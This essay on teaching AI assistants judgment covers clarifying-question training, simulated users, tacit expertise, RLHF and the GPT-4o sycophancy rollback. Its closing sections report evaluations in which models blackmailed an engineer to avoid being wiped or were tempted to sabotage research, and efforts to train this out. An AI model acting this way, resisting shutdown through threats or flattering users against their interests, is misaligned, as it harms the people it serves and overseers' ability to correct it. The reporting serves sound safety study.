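CollabLLM, a training method that Wu, Galley and colleagues published in 2025, rewards the outcome of a whole conversation, so a question that doesn't help the user immediately still earns credit if it leads to a better result several turns later. But if only the outcome counts, an assistant has no reason to stop asking, because every reply might help a little. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, point out that the reward therefore needs a penalty for length, such as multiplying the quality of the final answer by $\gamma^n$ after $n$ questions. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9, an immediate answer with a quality of 0.6 earns a reward of 0.6. If one question raises the quality to 0.9, the reward is 0.81. If a second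 raises it to 0.95, the reward falls to 0.77, so the assistant should stop after one.

Mukherjee and colleagues also show how little separates copying from learning by reward. Their method collects conversations once, scores each with a reward $r$, and makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{conversations}} r \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is what the assistant wrote at turn $t$ and $h_t$ is the conversation up to that point. If every $r$ is 1, this is ordinary SFT. If $r$ is 1 for the best conversations and 0 for the others, it is SFT on selected examples. A second version subtracts the average score for the task, which gives worse-than-average conversations a negative weight. The model then learns to avoid the assistant's replies in those conversations, which it cannot learn by copying good examples alone.

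On one set of science questions, the untrained model was right 38 per cent of the time. SFT on the best conversations raised this to 70 per cent, and the second version of the weighted method raised it to 80 per cent. However, the simulated user followed a fixed script, presenting the problem, telling the assistant to think harder, and asking for a final answer, whatever the assistant had said. The results are evidence that scoring examples is useful, but we can learn little from them about clarifying questions.

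### Who plays the user

An assistant that learns from whole conversations needs someone to talk to, and real people are too slow and expensive for most of the training, so CollabLLM and many similar methods use a language model told to play the user. These simulated users tend to be cooperative and well organised, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and hold information back.

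In the study by Suh and colleagues, an assistant that had practised with such a role-player served people no better than the untrained original, but one that had practised with an imitation of real users served them better. When participants compared the two trained assistants, they preferred the latter 57 per cent of the time (margin of error about 4 points). Each participant worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns and chose between two replies at every turn.

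The gain is modest but real, and tests with other simulators help explain it. Both trained assistants scored about 89 out of 100 with the role-playing partner. With the simulator that imitated real users, the assistant trained on role-play scored only 73 and the other scored 82.5. In a related comparison, the gap widened as conversations went on. Giving the role-player varied personalities, such as an impatient one, closed much but not all of the gap in these tests.

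Both assistants in this comparison learned from rewards given by language models that could see the user's goal, not by copying a helper. The result is therefore evidence for imitating the principal, but it doesn't show how well an assistant trained to copy a good helper would have done.

### Can better examples teach judgment?

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form and that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgment. A common version of this idea is that imitation can teach whatever somebody can demonstrate, but not what people can only judge when they see it.

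The maths experiment shows that the line is not so sharp. Deciding whether a problem is complete takes judgment, and Qwen learned a good deal of it from examples. The result depended on the quality of those examples, so the model was partly copying Wang and colleagues' judgment about which ones to keep. They had removed problems if the gap was too obvious, didn't prevent a solution, or couldn't be resolved by asking a question. When they trained the same model on an equal number of unfiltered examples and let it reason before replying, it solved 27 per cent of the incomplete problems instead of 44 per cent.

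Poor examples therefore explain some of SFT's failures, but probably not all. Wang and colleagues used the same filtered problems for SFT and RL, and RL still did much better. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) combines the two methods. It uses SFT to teach a model to ask questions while reasoning, then RL with a simulated user to improve its decisions about whether a question is necessary. For the smaller models in the maths study, SFT followed by RL gave the best results.

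Reward alone does not teach good judgment either. Reflection trained its model on tasks such as customer service, where a simulated user often held back details and the assistant had to ask for them. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. To stop this, Reflection added two automatic graders to the reward. One penalised needless follow-up questions and other unnecessary content, and the other penalised withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. Reflection set the strength of each penalty according to how often the grader agreed with human reviewers. The limit on asking therefore came from people's judgments, and their approval can serve as a reward when no program can check the answer.

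None of these experiments used SFT on the examples most likely to help, which would be many real conversations in which a skilled person, knowing no more than the model, decided whether to ask and often decided not to. The meeting transcripts in Huang and colleagues' study come closest. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.51 to 0.57 after training on questions from them, but the training method compared preferred responses with rejected ones, so the improvement cannot be attributed to imitation alone.

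## Can the tacit part of expert help be recovered from records of it?

Harry Collins argues that a model would miss much of what experts know even if it could learn everything that can be worked out from a huge collection of such conversations, because experts learn it by talking to one another in small groups, and hardly anyone writes down what they say. Yet his research on expertise gives good reason to think a machine could learn a great deal from language alone.

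### Talking like an expert

Someone with interactional expertise can talk fluently about a specialist field without being able to do its work. Collins contrasts this with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. He has interactional expertise himself. He spent more than 40 years among the physicists who detect gravitational waves, and by the late 1990s he could discuss technical questions with them fluently, though he had never built apparatus or done calculations for the field.

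Collins thinks such people can make sound technical judgments too. The managers of a large scientific project choose between technologies they have never worked on. Even a practising physicist masters only one or two of the field's specialities and learns about the others through conversation. Good assistants need this kind of expertise. A lawyer's secretary may never have argued a case, but after ten years in the office she can tell which letter her employer needs to see today.

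Collins tests for interactional expertise with the imitation game, the party game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two hidden people, a member of the group and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. When Collins played the pretender, a physicist set seven non-mathematical technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

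In another experiment, blind people passed as sighted more often than sighted people passed as blind, by 86 per cent to 13 per cent. Collins had predicted this, because blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while few sighted people talk much with blind people. There were few players, and *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes the earliest games, on colour blindness and perfect pitch, as "noisy" and inefficient. *The Modified Imitation Game* reports that researchers have also used the game to test how well healthcare professionals understand their patients' experiences. This is closer to a test of helpers, though a nurse could describe a patient's fear accurately without doing anything to relieve it.

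Collins suggests that a person who had always used a wheelchair could, in principle, understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, just by talking with players at length. He calls this a bold conjecture, which can be useful even if false. If it is true, a language model's lack of a body need not stop it from understanding what nurses or tennis players do. But this person would learn by taking part in conversations, whereas a model learns mostly by reading.

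### Machines in the imitation game

Researchers have since tested language models in the role of the pretender. In Segersven and Arminen's small pilot study, *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (2025), rock climbers questioned ChatGPT-4. The model passed as a climber on several subjects but not on the bodily experience of climbing.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people each question a hidden person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, then try to identify the human. The researchers expected the model to fail, because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In an earlier study, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Of the 36 participants, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the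 model and 3 were undecided.

Many of the judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human writer. They did so in 23 rounds and were right in only two. In most of these rounds, the model had written the more colloquial reply. One judge picked a reply because it had a missing comma and a casual verb form. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result depends on what the judges believe about machines as well as on what the machine can do.

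The model had learned to write as people in Finland speak without having grown up there. The researchers also made it harder to detect by telling it how long the human's answer was. The game tested whether the model sounded like a member of the group, not whether it would judge a situation as a member would. People who depend on an assistant can make the same mistake as the judges. Paid raters in *The False Promise* made it when they overrated models that had copied a capable assistant's style.

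### Why reading is not an upbringing

*Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) argues that a language model trained on much of what people have written has still missed the most important part of an education. Children first learn to speak and acquire basic moral ideas in a family. At school they learn to read and write, and later, in higher education or an apprenticeship, they learn the language and skills of a specialist group. A language model starts with text, most of the way through the second stage.

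Collins thinks the early stage works because it is narrow. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time, and he speculates that this is how a child learns that the world is stable and that some statements are true. Research scientists also develop new ideas in small groups whose members trust one another and control who joins. A model trained on the internet, by contrast, gets text from experts and cranks together. It can learn how often people express each view, but a view's frequency may not match how seriously a society takes it. Collins imagines a newborn who can read and is given the whole internet instead of a family. He thinks this child would form no stable picture of the world either, so the problem would remain even if machines were conscious.

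Part of Collins's evidence was a list of six books that ChatGPT said he had written, four of which it had garbled or invented. These errors show the model was unreliable, but not that the lack of a childhood made it so. Developers also select what a model reads, and then train it on people's judgments of its answers, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. He concedes that neural networks come closer to human socialisation than any earlier AI did, and that machines able to understand speech and recognise objects might one day go through something like the early stage of socialisation.

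### The paper that physicists ignored

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) makes a more specific case against records. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One reader remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but none of the physicists intended to follow it up. Collins asked why and listed eight reasons.

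He supplied one of these himself, namely that a physicist's training directs attention to some work and away from the rest. The physicists gave the other seven, including subtle features of the paper's style. They had never heard of the journal, the paper's author, or any similar article by that author, who had little record of scientific achievement. The journal and the paper kept returning to the same few authors and citations. The paper also looked like a typical cranky attack on relativity, a cause that physicists had long ago stopped taking seriously.

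Collins and Thorne think that only the ground about citations could become a formal rule, and even then nobody would know where to set the limit. They joke that their own paper, which cites Collins often, might fail it. They regard the other grounds as tacit, and mostly as collective tacit knowledge, which depends on a group's shared judgments. Physicists acquire it largely by talking in closed groups. They argue that models have no access to that talk, because models are not in the meetings and little of what people say there is written down.

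Still, the physicists put seven of the grounds into words when Collins asked, but their list leaves out how to weigh them. One ground is that nobody has heard of the author, which is true of every newcomer, so a reader who applied it strictly would ignore all newcomers. One physicist acknowledged the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein", and physicists had once considered a surprising claim by Joe Weber because they respected him.

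A model could find traces of these judgments in writing. For example, physicists rarely cite journals they ignore. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might stumble on similar criteria, but object that relying on statistics would rule out anything new. The physicists' own grounds have the same weakness, though, since most of them also count against anything unfamiliar. An experiment could show whether a model would weigh these grounds much worse than a physicist does, but Collins and Thorne report no test in which models assessed the paper.

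Recording the meetings might not be enough either. A model that listened to gravitational-wave physicists would still lack the general training in physics that they think it would need to make these judgments. They say Collins also lacks this training, after 45 years in the field. So even by his own account, passing the imitation game doesn't prove that someone has an expert's judgment.

### The goat after the apocalypse

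Collins and Thorne did run an experiment on a different claim, that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write more down. They used the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle named after a game show host. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to door B. Door A still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, so door B now has a two-in-three chance, and the contestant should switch.

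In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, but Collins and Thorne suspect that those versions had learned from discussions of Fraser's puzzle or that developers had corrected the answer. To test this, they needed a variation that nobody had written about, so they described a few survivors of an apocalypse playing the game with boxes and asked whether the contestant should switch.

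In April 2025, all 20 models that Collins and Thorne tried recommended switching. The few answers that mentioned the apocalypse mostly described the logic as the same. Fourteen people also replied, and Collins and Thorne set aside two replies that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat, which gives milk and meat. Someone who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one, or take the goat in box C if the rules allow it.

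This resembles the test of responsiveness, because the question is the same as in the original puzzle but the new situation changes what the contestant probably wants. The models' answers did not reflect that change. The comparison slightly favours the people, who had just heard the original puzzle explained and might have guessed that the new version had a twist. Still, the difference between at least 10 in 14 for the people and 0 in 20 for the models is too large to ignore.

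The explanation is harder to accept because ChatGPT also perfectly answered another of Collins's variations, in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way in. Few people had probably written about that version, so the model had apparently applied something it had learned about glass doors to a different kind of clue. Collins and Thorne admit that its success remains a puzzle.

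The models might also have failed because the standard answer is so common in print that it outweighed the new detail. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, and cite a model that put a cat's chance of being alive at 50 per cent although the question said the cat was dead when it went into the box. A better model might avoid this even if nothing new were written about the puzzle.

They expected models to handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, once people had discussed their paper. A newer model that mentions the goat's value may have read about the puzzle or may reason better, so its success would not settle the matter. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to invent new variations for each test and keep them unpublished.

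### What a model found in 320 conversations

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that records contain some of what experts fail to say. The study used real online maths lessons with children in their first five years of school. Each record contains the last four messages before the tutor's reply, ending with the child's mistake. In one, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child says Mike has ten left. The original tutor, a novice, replied that this was a good try and awarded a point. An expert, asked later what they would have said, suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

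Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and turned their account into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify its purpose. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both the novice's and the expert's reply to each mistake, and asked it to write out how the experts think. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort and later asking questions to lead the child to see the mistake.

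In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 mistakes it had not seen before, following either the steps drawn from the conversations or the experts' own account. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. The average score was 0.246 points higher with the steps drawn from the conversations. Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations worked no better than the experts' account, so the conversations made a difference.

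In the second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths each replied to five mistakes, some after reading guidance and others without any. The table shows how far their replies fell short of the experts', averaged over usefulness and caring.

| Guidance for the novices | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
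| The experts' own account | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The best guidance narrowed the gap by 0.517 points more than the experts' account did. Novices who used the best guidance scored about as well as the experts.

### Kindness and usefulness

Compared with the experts' account, the new guidance raised the score for caring by 0.45 points in the first study and 0.82 in the second, while the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant in either. Novices who used the guidance began about 60 per cent of their replies with something like "Great job" or "Good try". But praise is a polimorphic action, which means it has to vary with the people and the occasion. A child who has guessed at random may need a different response from one who has tried hard, and a tutor who praises both in the same words is not being responsive.

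This part of the skill was not hard to put into words either. Cho and colleagues also tested general tips from two university teaching websites, and these scored about as well overall as the new guidance and at least as well on caring. The experts' account may have done worse because it was a list of categories, with encouragement as one option among many, while GPT-4o wrote instructions that a beginner could follow immediately. If so, much of the gain came from better instructions and not from uncovering anything tacit.

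Usefulness is better evidence of hidden expertise. The guidance from the conversations scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher for usefulness than the two sets of general tips, so GPT-4o had learned something about teaching maths that advice for all subjects left out. But it did not clearly learn more than the experts had managed to put into words.

The scoring also deserves some caution, because GPT-4o rated its own replies above those of the experts it had learned from. Cho and colleagues got similar results when they used Grok for the scoring and when they repeated the first study with two newer Claude models, though Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, failed to extract useful guidance. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies. Their ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on usefulness (0.54).

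Cho and colleagues argue that GPT-4o was learning how experts make decisions, not just copying their style, because its guidance was poor after one to three conversations and improved with more. But a model learning only a style might improve with more conversations too. A stricter test would use two children who gave the same wrong answer for different reasons, and check whether the guidance led to a suitable reply for each.

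### Proofs and people

Collins and Thorne say that models match doctoral students at searching the literature but not at original thought. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. Nobody had written the models' proof before, so they could not have found it in the written record.

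Collins and Thorne do accept that machines can make discoveries in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on their methods that progress takes only time and resources. They might put mathematics in this category, since the rules of proof are fixed. But mathematicians knew those rules and had not found a proof in 35 years. If hypernormal science includes problems like this one, it includes some work that needs original thought.

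The proof is weaker evidence about whether models have acquired experts' tacit knowledge. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess, because grandmasters take in the whole board in a way that nobody could program. As Collins recounts, computers won by calculating a little further ahead than people had thought necessary. Dreyfus may still have been right that the machines did not play as grandmasters do. A model could likewise find a proof without acquiring a mathematician's sense of which ideas are promising.

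A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and fail at nearly all of them, and the check will still identify any that succeed. But an assistant who has to decline a wedding invitation from her employer's oldest friend gets only one attempt. No program can check whether the letter will hurt him, and he may never say whether it did.

The proof therefore refutes the general argument that a machine trained on text can produce only what people have already written, but it does not supply the missing evidence about people. Better reasoning should help an assistant draw conclusions from what it knows about someone, for example that a survivor might prefer a goat. But if it has mistaken someone's disagreement for confusion, as Turner did with his silent head of department, it may still give the wrong help even if its reasoning is perfect.

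### What a transcript leaves out

Some transcripts do not contain the request. Cho and colleagues had 280 conversations for testing but could use only 122, because the four messages in each of the others did not show which maths problem the child was working on. The tutor and the child both knew the problem, so neither had any reason to repeat it.

The records also end before anyone could know whether the help had worked. They do not show what the child said next, or whether she could solve a similar problem a week later. The expert replies had no effect to record, because the experts wrote them afterwards and the children never saw them. A learner that copies these replies therefore relies on experts usually being right. Experts sometimes write replies that would confuse a child, and the learner has no way to identify them.

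The principal's later satisfaction would be useful evidence even where it measures success imperfectly. Suppose an assistant's files contain two equally polite refusals, and one recipient never spoke to the principal again. If the files don't record this, a machine that learns from them will treat both letters as good examples.

Most transcripts also leave out silences. A written record of the surgeon's lesson to her two trainees would include the request for a freer and perhaps a note that the nurse passed it, but not the nurse's early turn to the trolley, which was the best sign that she was following the lesson. Video would have captured that turn, and a transcript with precise timings would at least preserve the pauses in a conversation. But a pause can mean disagreement, boredom or a search for the right word, and a learner needs other evidence to tell which.

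Help that somebody rightly withheld is the hardest to find in a record. Suppose an assistant gets 200 calls in a month while her employer is in meetings, and interrupts him for ten of them. If the records contain only the interruptions, a machine that copies them learns to interrupt every time. Adding the other 190 calls would show that she interrupts for only 5 per cent. But perhaps she was away from her desk for 20 of those calls and would have interrupted for some of them. Unless the records show where she was, the machine will treat all 20 as calls she decided could wait.

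Written text probably has the same bias on a much larger scale, because people who don't know the answer to a question online usually post nothing. This may contribute to what Collins, Thorne and two colleagues call the "response imperative", models' tendency to answer whether or not they have good grounds. They argue that people learn through upbringing and schooling when to admit uncertainty, according to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026). Reflection trained a model to hold back, but did so with the model's own attempts and a scoring rule rather than records of people holding back.

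Better records could fill some of these gaps. An office could log the calls its assistant did not pass on, note when she was away, and ask her employer a week later how each matter turned out. But he could not say whether she was right to keep a call from him unless someone told him about it, and he could not know how a meeting would have gone if she had interrupted it.

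## Can approval, correction or stated reasons teach what examples leave out?

If the employer learns that his assistant kept a call from him, he can usually say whether he would have wanted it, even if he could never write a rule for when to interrupt him. He can also correct her next attempt, or tell her why this caller mattered. Engineers also train language models with approval, correction and reasons, and each can supply something that examples of good help leave out.

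### Judging what one cannot do

People can often recognise good help that they could neither give nor specify. The employer may be unable to write a tactful letter to his oldest friend but still see at once which of two drafts would hurt the friend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability.

It begins with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. Engineers then train a separate neural network, called a reward model, to give each answer a number $r$ that predicts these choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

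$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If the two answers have the same score, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If A is one point ahead, its chance is 73 per cent, and if it is two points ahead, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with:

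$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $y$ is an answer that the policy $\pi$ writes, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, KL measures how much the two models' answers differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to that difference.

The reward model can score letters that nobody has judged, so the employer's taste can guide far more letters than he could read. His comparisons also include bad drafts, which help show the learner where acceptable work ends, as corrections do for an apprentice.

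But the formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every answer's score changes none of the probabilities. The comparisons therefore show which draft is better, but not whether either is good enough to send. If both drafts would hurt the friend and the employer should phone him instead, the employer's choice between the drafts won't show that.

RLHF can also turn people's mild preference into something the model does almost every time. Suppose people choose a flattering reply over a frank one 60 per cent of the time. A model that copied the chosen replies would flatter 60 per cent of the time. A reward model would score flattery about 0.405 points higher than frankness. If the starting model flatters half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy that does best under the second formula multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 58,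 and so flatters 98 per cent of the time. This helps when people prefer replies that serve their goals, because the assistant can become more consistent than the people who taught it, but does harm when they prefer replies that don't.

### Help that pleases

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

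OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After fine-tuning, the company trains a model with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

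A small calculation shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.58. If its share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64, even though the scores from each signal are unchanged.

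OpenAI called this diagnosis an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. The diagnosis is still plausible, because users click the button right after reading a reply, before they know whether the advice was any good. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, who used to work there, went further in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

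Sycophancy is a failure of responsiveness, because the assistant responds to what a person would like to hear instead of what she is trying to achieve. If two people ask for its opinion of their business plans, a sycophantic assistant praises both, even if one plan is sound and the other would ruin its owner.

OpenAI's staff spend time talking to a new model before launch, and some of the expert testers warned that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they could not say exactly what was wrong. Nobody flagged sycophancy in these sessions, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released it because of that approval and later called this the wrong decision.

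So the testers' tacit judgment was a better guide than the users' votes. Both were forms of approval, but the testers had spent longer with the model and were comparing it with a standard of good behaviour they knew well. This is only one case, and testers who feel uneasy about a model may often be wrong, but it suggests that what a learner gets from approval depends heavily on who gives it and when.

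People also want different things. If 60 per cent of users always prefer flattery and 40 per cent always dislike it, the votes look the same as they would if every user mildly preferred it, and the policy in the calculation above would flatter nearly all of the 40 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality cannot suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

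Developers can reduce sycophancy once they have a test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to fix ten known failings of language models, including sycophancy and deception. The agents proposed methods, trained a model for about half an hour at a time, and kept what improved its scores on public tests. Their best methods reduced the failings significantly, and the improvement carried over to a test they had not used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But somebody has to notice a failing before anyone can build a test for it, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy in April 2025.

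### Marking every word

Approval shows a learner that one answer was better than another, and a correction can show where an answer went wrong. In on-policy distillation, a small model (the student) writes an answer, and a more capable model (the teacher) scores every word. Like DAgger, this trains the student on situations that its own choices led to.

The mark depends on how likely each model thought the word was. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

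$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_S(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student wrote before word $t$. Suppose Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the student writes that he has "ten" left. If the student gave that word a probability of 30 per cent and the teacher gives it 0.1 per cent, the word adds $\log 300$, or 5.7, to the sum. A word that both models think equally likely adds nothing. When a 500-word solution ends in a wrong answer, reinforcement learning that checks only the answer gives the whole solution a single mark. The teacher marks each of the 500 words, and the worst marks show where the mistake is.

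The extra detail can save a lot of computation. Verma reports that Alibaba's language-model team, Qwen, reached a leading score in mathematics this way with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed. But Zhang, Gai and colleagues had an expert model score a learner's own answers and found that the method does not always beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

A teacher can also teach the wrong lesson when it has information the student lacks. Suppose the teacher has been told which of two pairs of scissors the surgeon wants, while the student has not and each pair is equally likely. The teacher gives the right pair a probability of 98 per cent, the wrong pair 1 per cent, and the question "Which scissors?" 1 per cent, because it has no need to ask. Even if the teacher corrects every attempt, the student that minimises the sum above asks less than 5 per cent of the time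 and guesses the rest of the time.

### Learning to take correction

The teacher's knowledge helps more if the teacher can put it into words. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use what a teacher told it during a conversation. They took the idea from child development, where "social meta-learning" means learning how to learn from other people.

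The student, a model with 12 billion parameters, practised on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. The teacher was another language model, which had the right answer and commented on the student's attempts. They had up to four turns each, and the student earned a reward for reaching the right answer before the conversation ended, with a larger reward for reaching it sooner. It could therefore gain by getting information from the teacher, which the scissors student could not do.

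Students trained on mathematics also became better at using feedback on computer programs, where the teacher could see which tests a program had failed. The transfer also worked from programming to mathematics. Students kept improving for ten turns, although they had practised with only four. A more capable teacher made little difference during training, so a model can apparently learn to take correction from an equally capable one.

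In another test, a simulated "lazy user" revealed each school mathematics problem one piece at a time. The students had never practised on incomplete problems. The table compares their scores with their scores on the same problems stated in full.

| Training | Whole problem at once | Problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| SFT on written solutions | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| RL on single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
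| SFT on successful conversations | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| RL on conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Reward made little difference here unless the model practised in conversation. Supervised fine-tuning on only the student's own successful conversations with the teacher achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement that reinforcement learning did. Unlike ordinary examples of good answers, these conversations contain mistakes, the teacher's comments on them, and better second attempts. But even the best student lost about 24 points when it received the problem in pieces.

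The students still rarely asked questions. To encourage them to ask more, Cook and colleagues added a stage of SFT before RL, in which they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions, most often at the start of a conversation. After both stages, the student was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask a clarifying question when it was given a problem in pieces. As in some of the earlier experiments on clarifying questions, the model that wrote the example questions could see the solution. That did less harm here, perhaps because the student went on to practise and got no reward for unproductive questions.

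All these tasks had a right answer that a program could check, and the goal never changed during a conversation. The teacher also knew the answer, so the student had little chance to learn to recognize mistaken corrections. A person who corrects an assistant may be wrong about the facts but right about what she wants, and an assistant that defers to her on both is becoming sycophantic. The experiments show that a model can learn a general skill of using feedback, but they do not test whether it can follow a person's wishes without accepting her factual errors.

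### Examples with reasons

A stated reason can apply to many attempts, whereas a correction applies to only one. In the earlier example of an assistant deciding when to interrupt her employer, 64 policies fitted her records. Suppose the six situations missing from those records are the ones that involve salespeople. If he says "I never want to hear from salespeople, because my partner does all the buying", only one of the 64 policies still fits. Because he gave his reason, she also knows what to do about salespeople if the partner resigns.

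Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run experiments on ethical conduct to test what reasons add to examples. In 2025 the company had found that leading models sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, a model read company emails showing that a man called Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

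Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, with answers in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Then they used the same sort of dilemma but told the model that wrote the answers to think carefully about its values and about society's rules. They removed this instruction before training, so Claude Sonnet 4 was trained only on the resulting answers, in which the assistant did the right thing and explained why.

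| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with better reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent is the most informative because the assistant did the right thing in every example in both cases. The answers may also have differed in other ways, but the gap is large, and repeating some of the measurements with equal numbers of examples gave similar results.

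### Advice and stories

Training on the examples of advice generalized further. In these examples, a person has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or avoiding supervision, and the assistant helps her think it through. Although the person is tempted and the assistant is not, this training worked as well on the three dilemmas as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those dilemmas.

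It also did better on a separate automatic audit for a much wider range of misconduct. Training on similar dilemmas improved the scores on those dilemmas but didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it hides the symptom that would have revealed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

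Most of the benefit came from what the advice said, and switching from dilemmas to advice achieved very little by itself. A model drafted each answer, and then a model rewrote it to agree more closely with the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without the rewriting, the student misbehaved in 19 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent.

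Kutasov and colleagues also taught the principles directly. They generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents that discussed the constitution, and stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a model on this material before it learned to hold conversations. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large collection reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. These rates are higher than those in the table because the model had much less other training. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

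They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. Pretraining includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines, and the new stories gave the model better examples to fall back on. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

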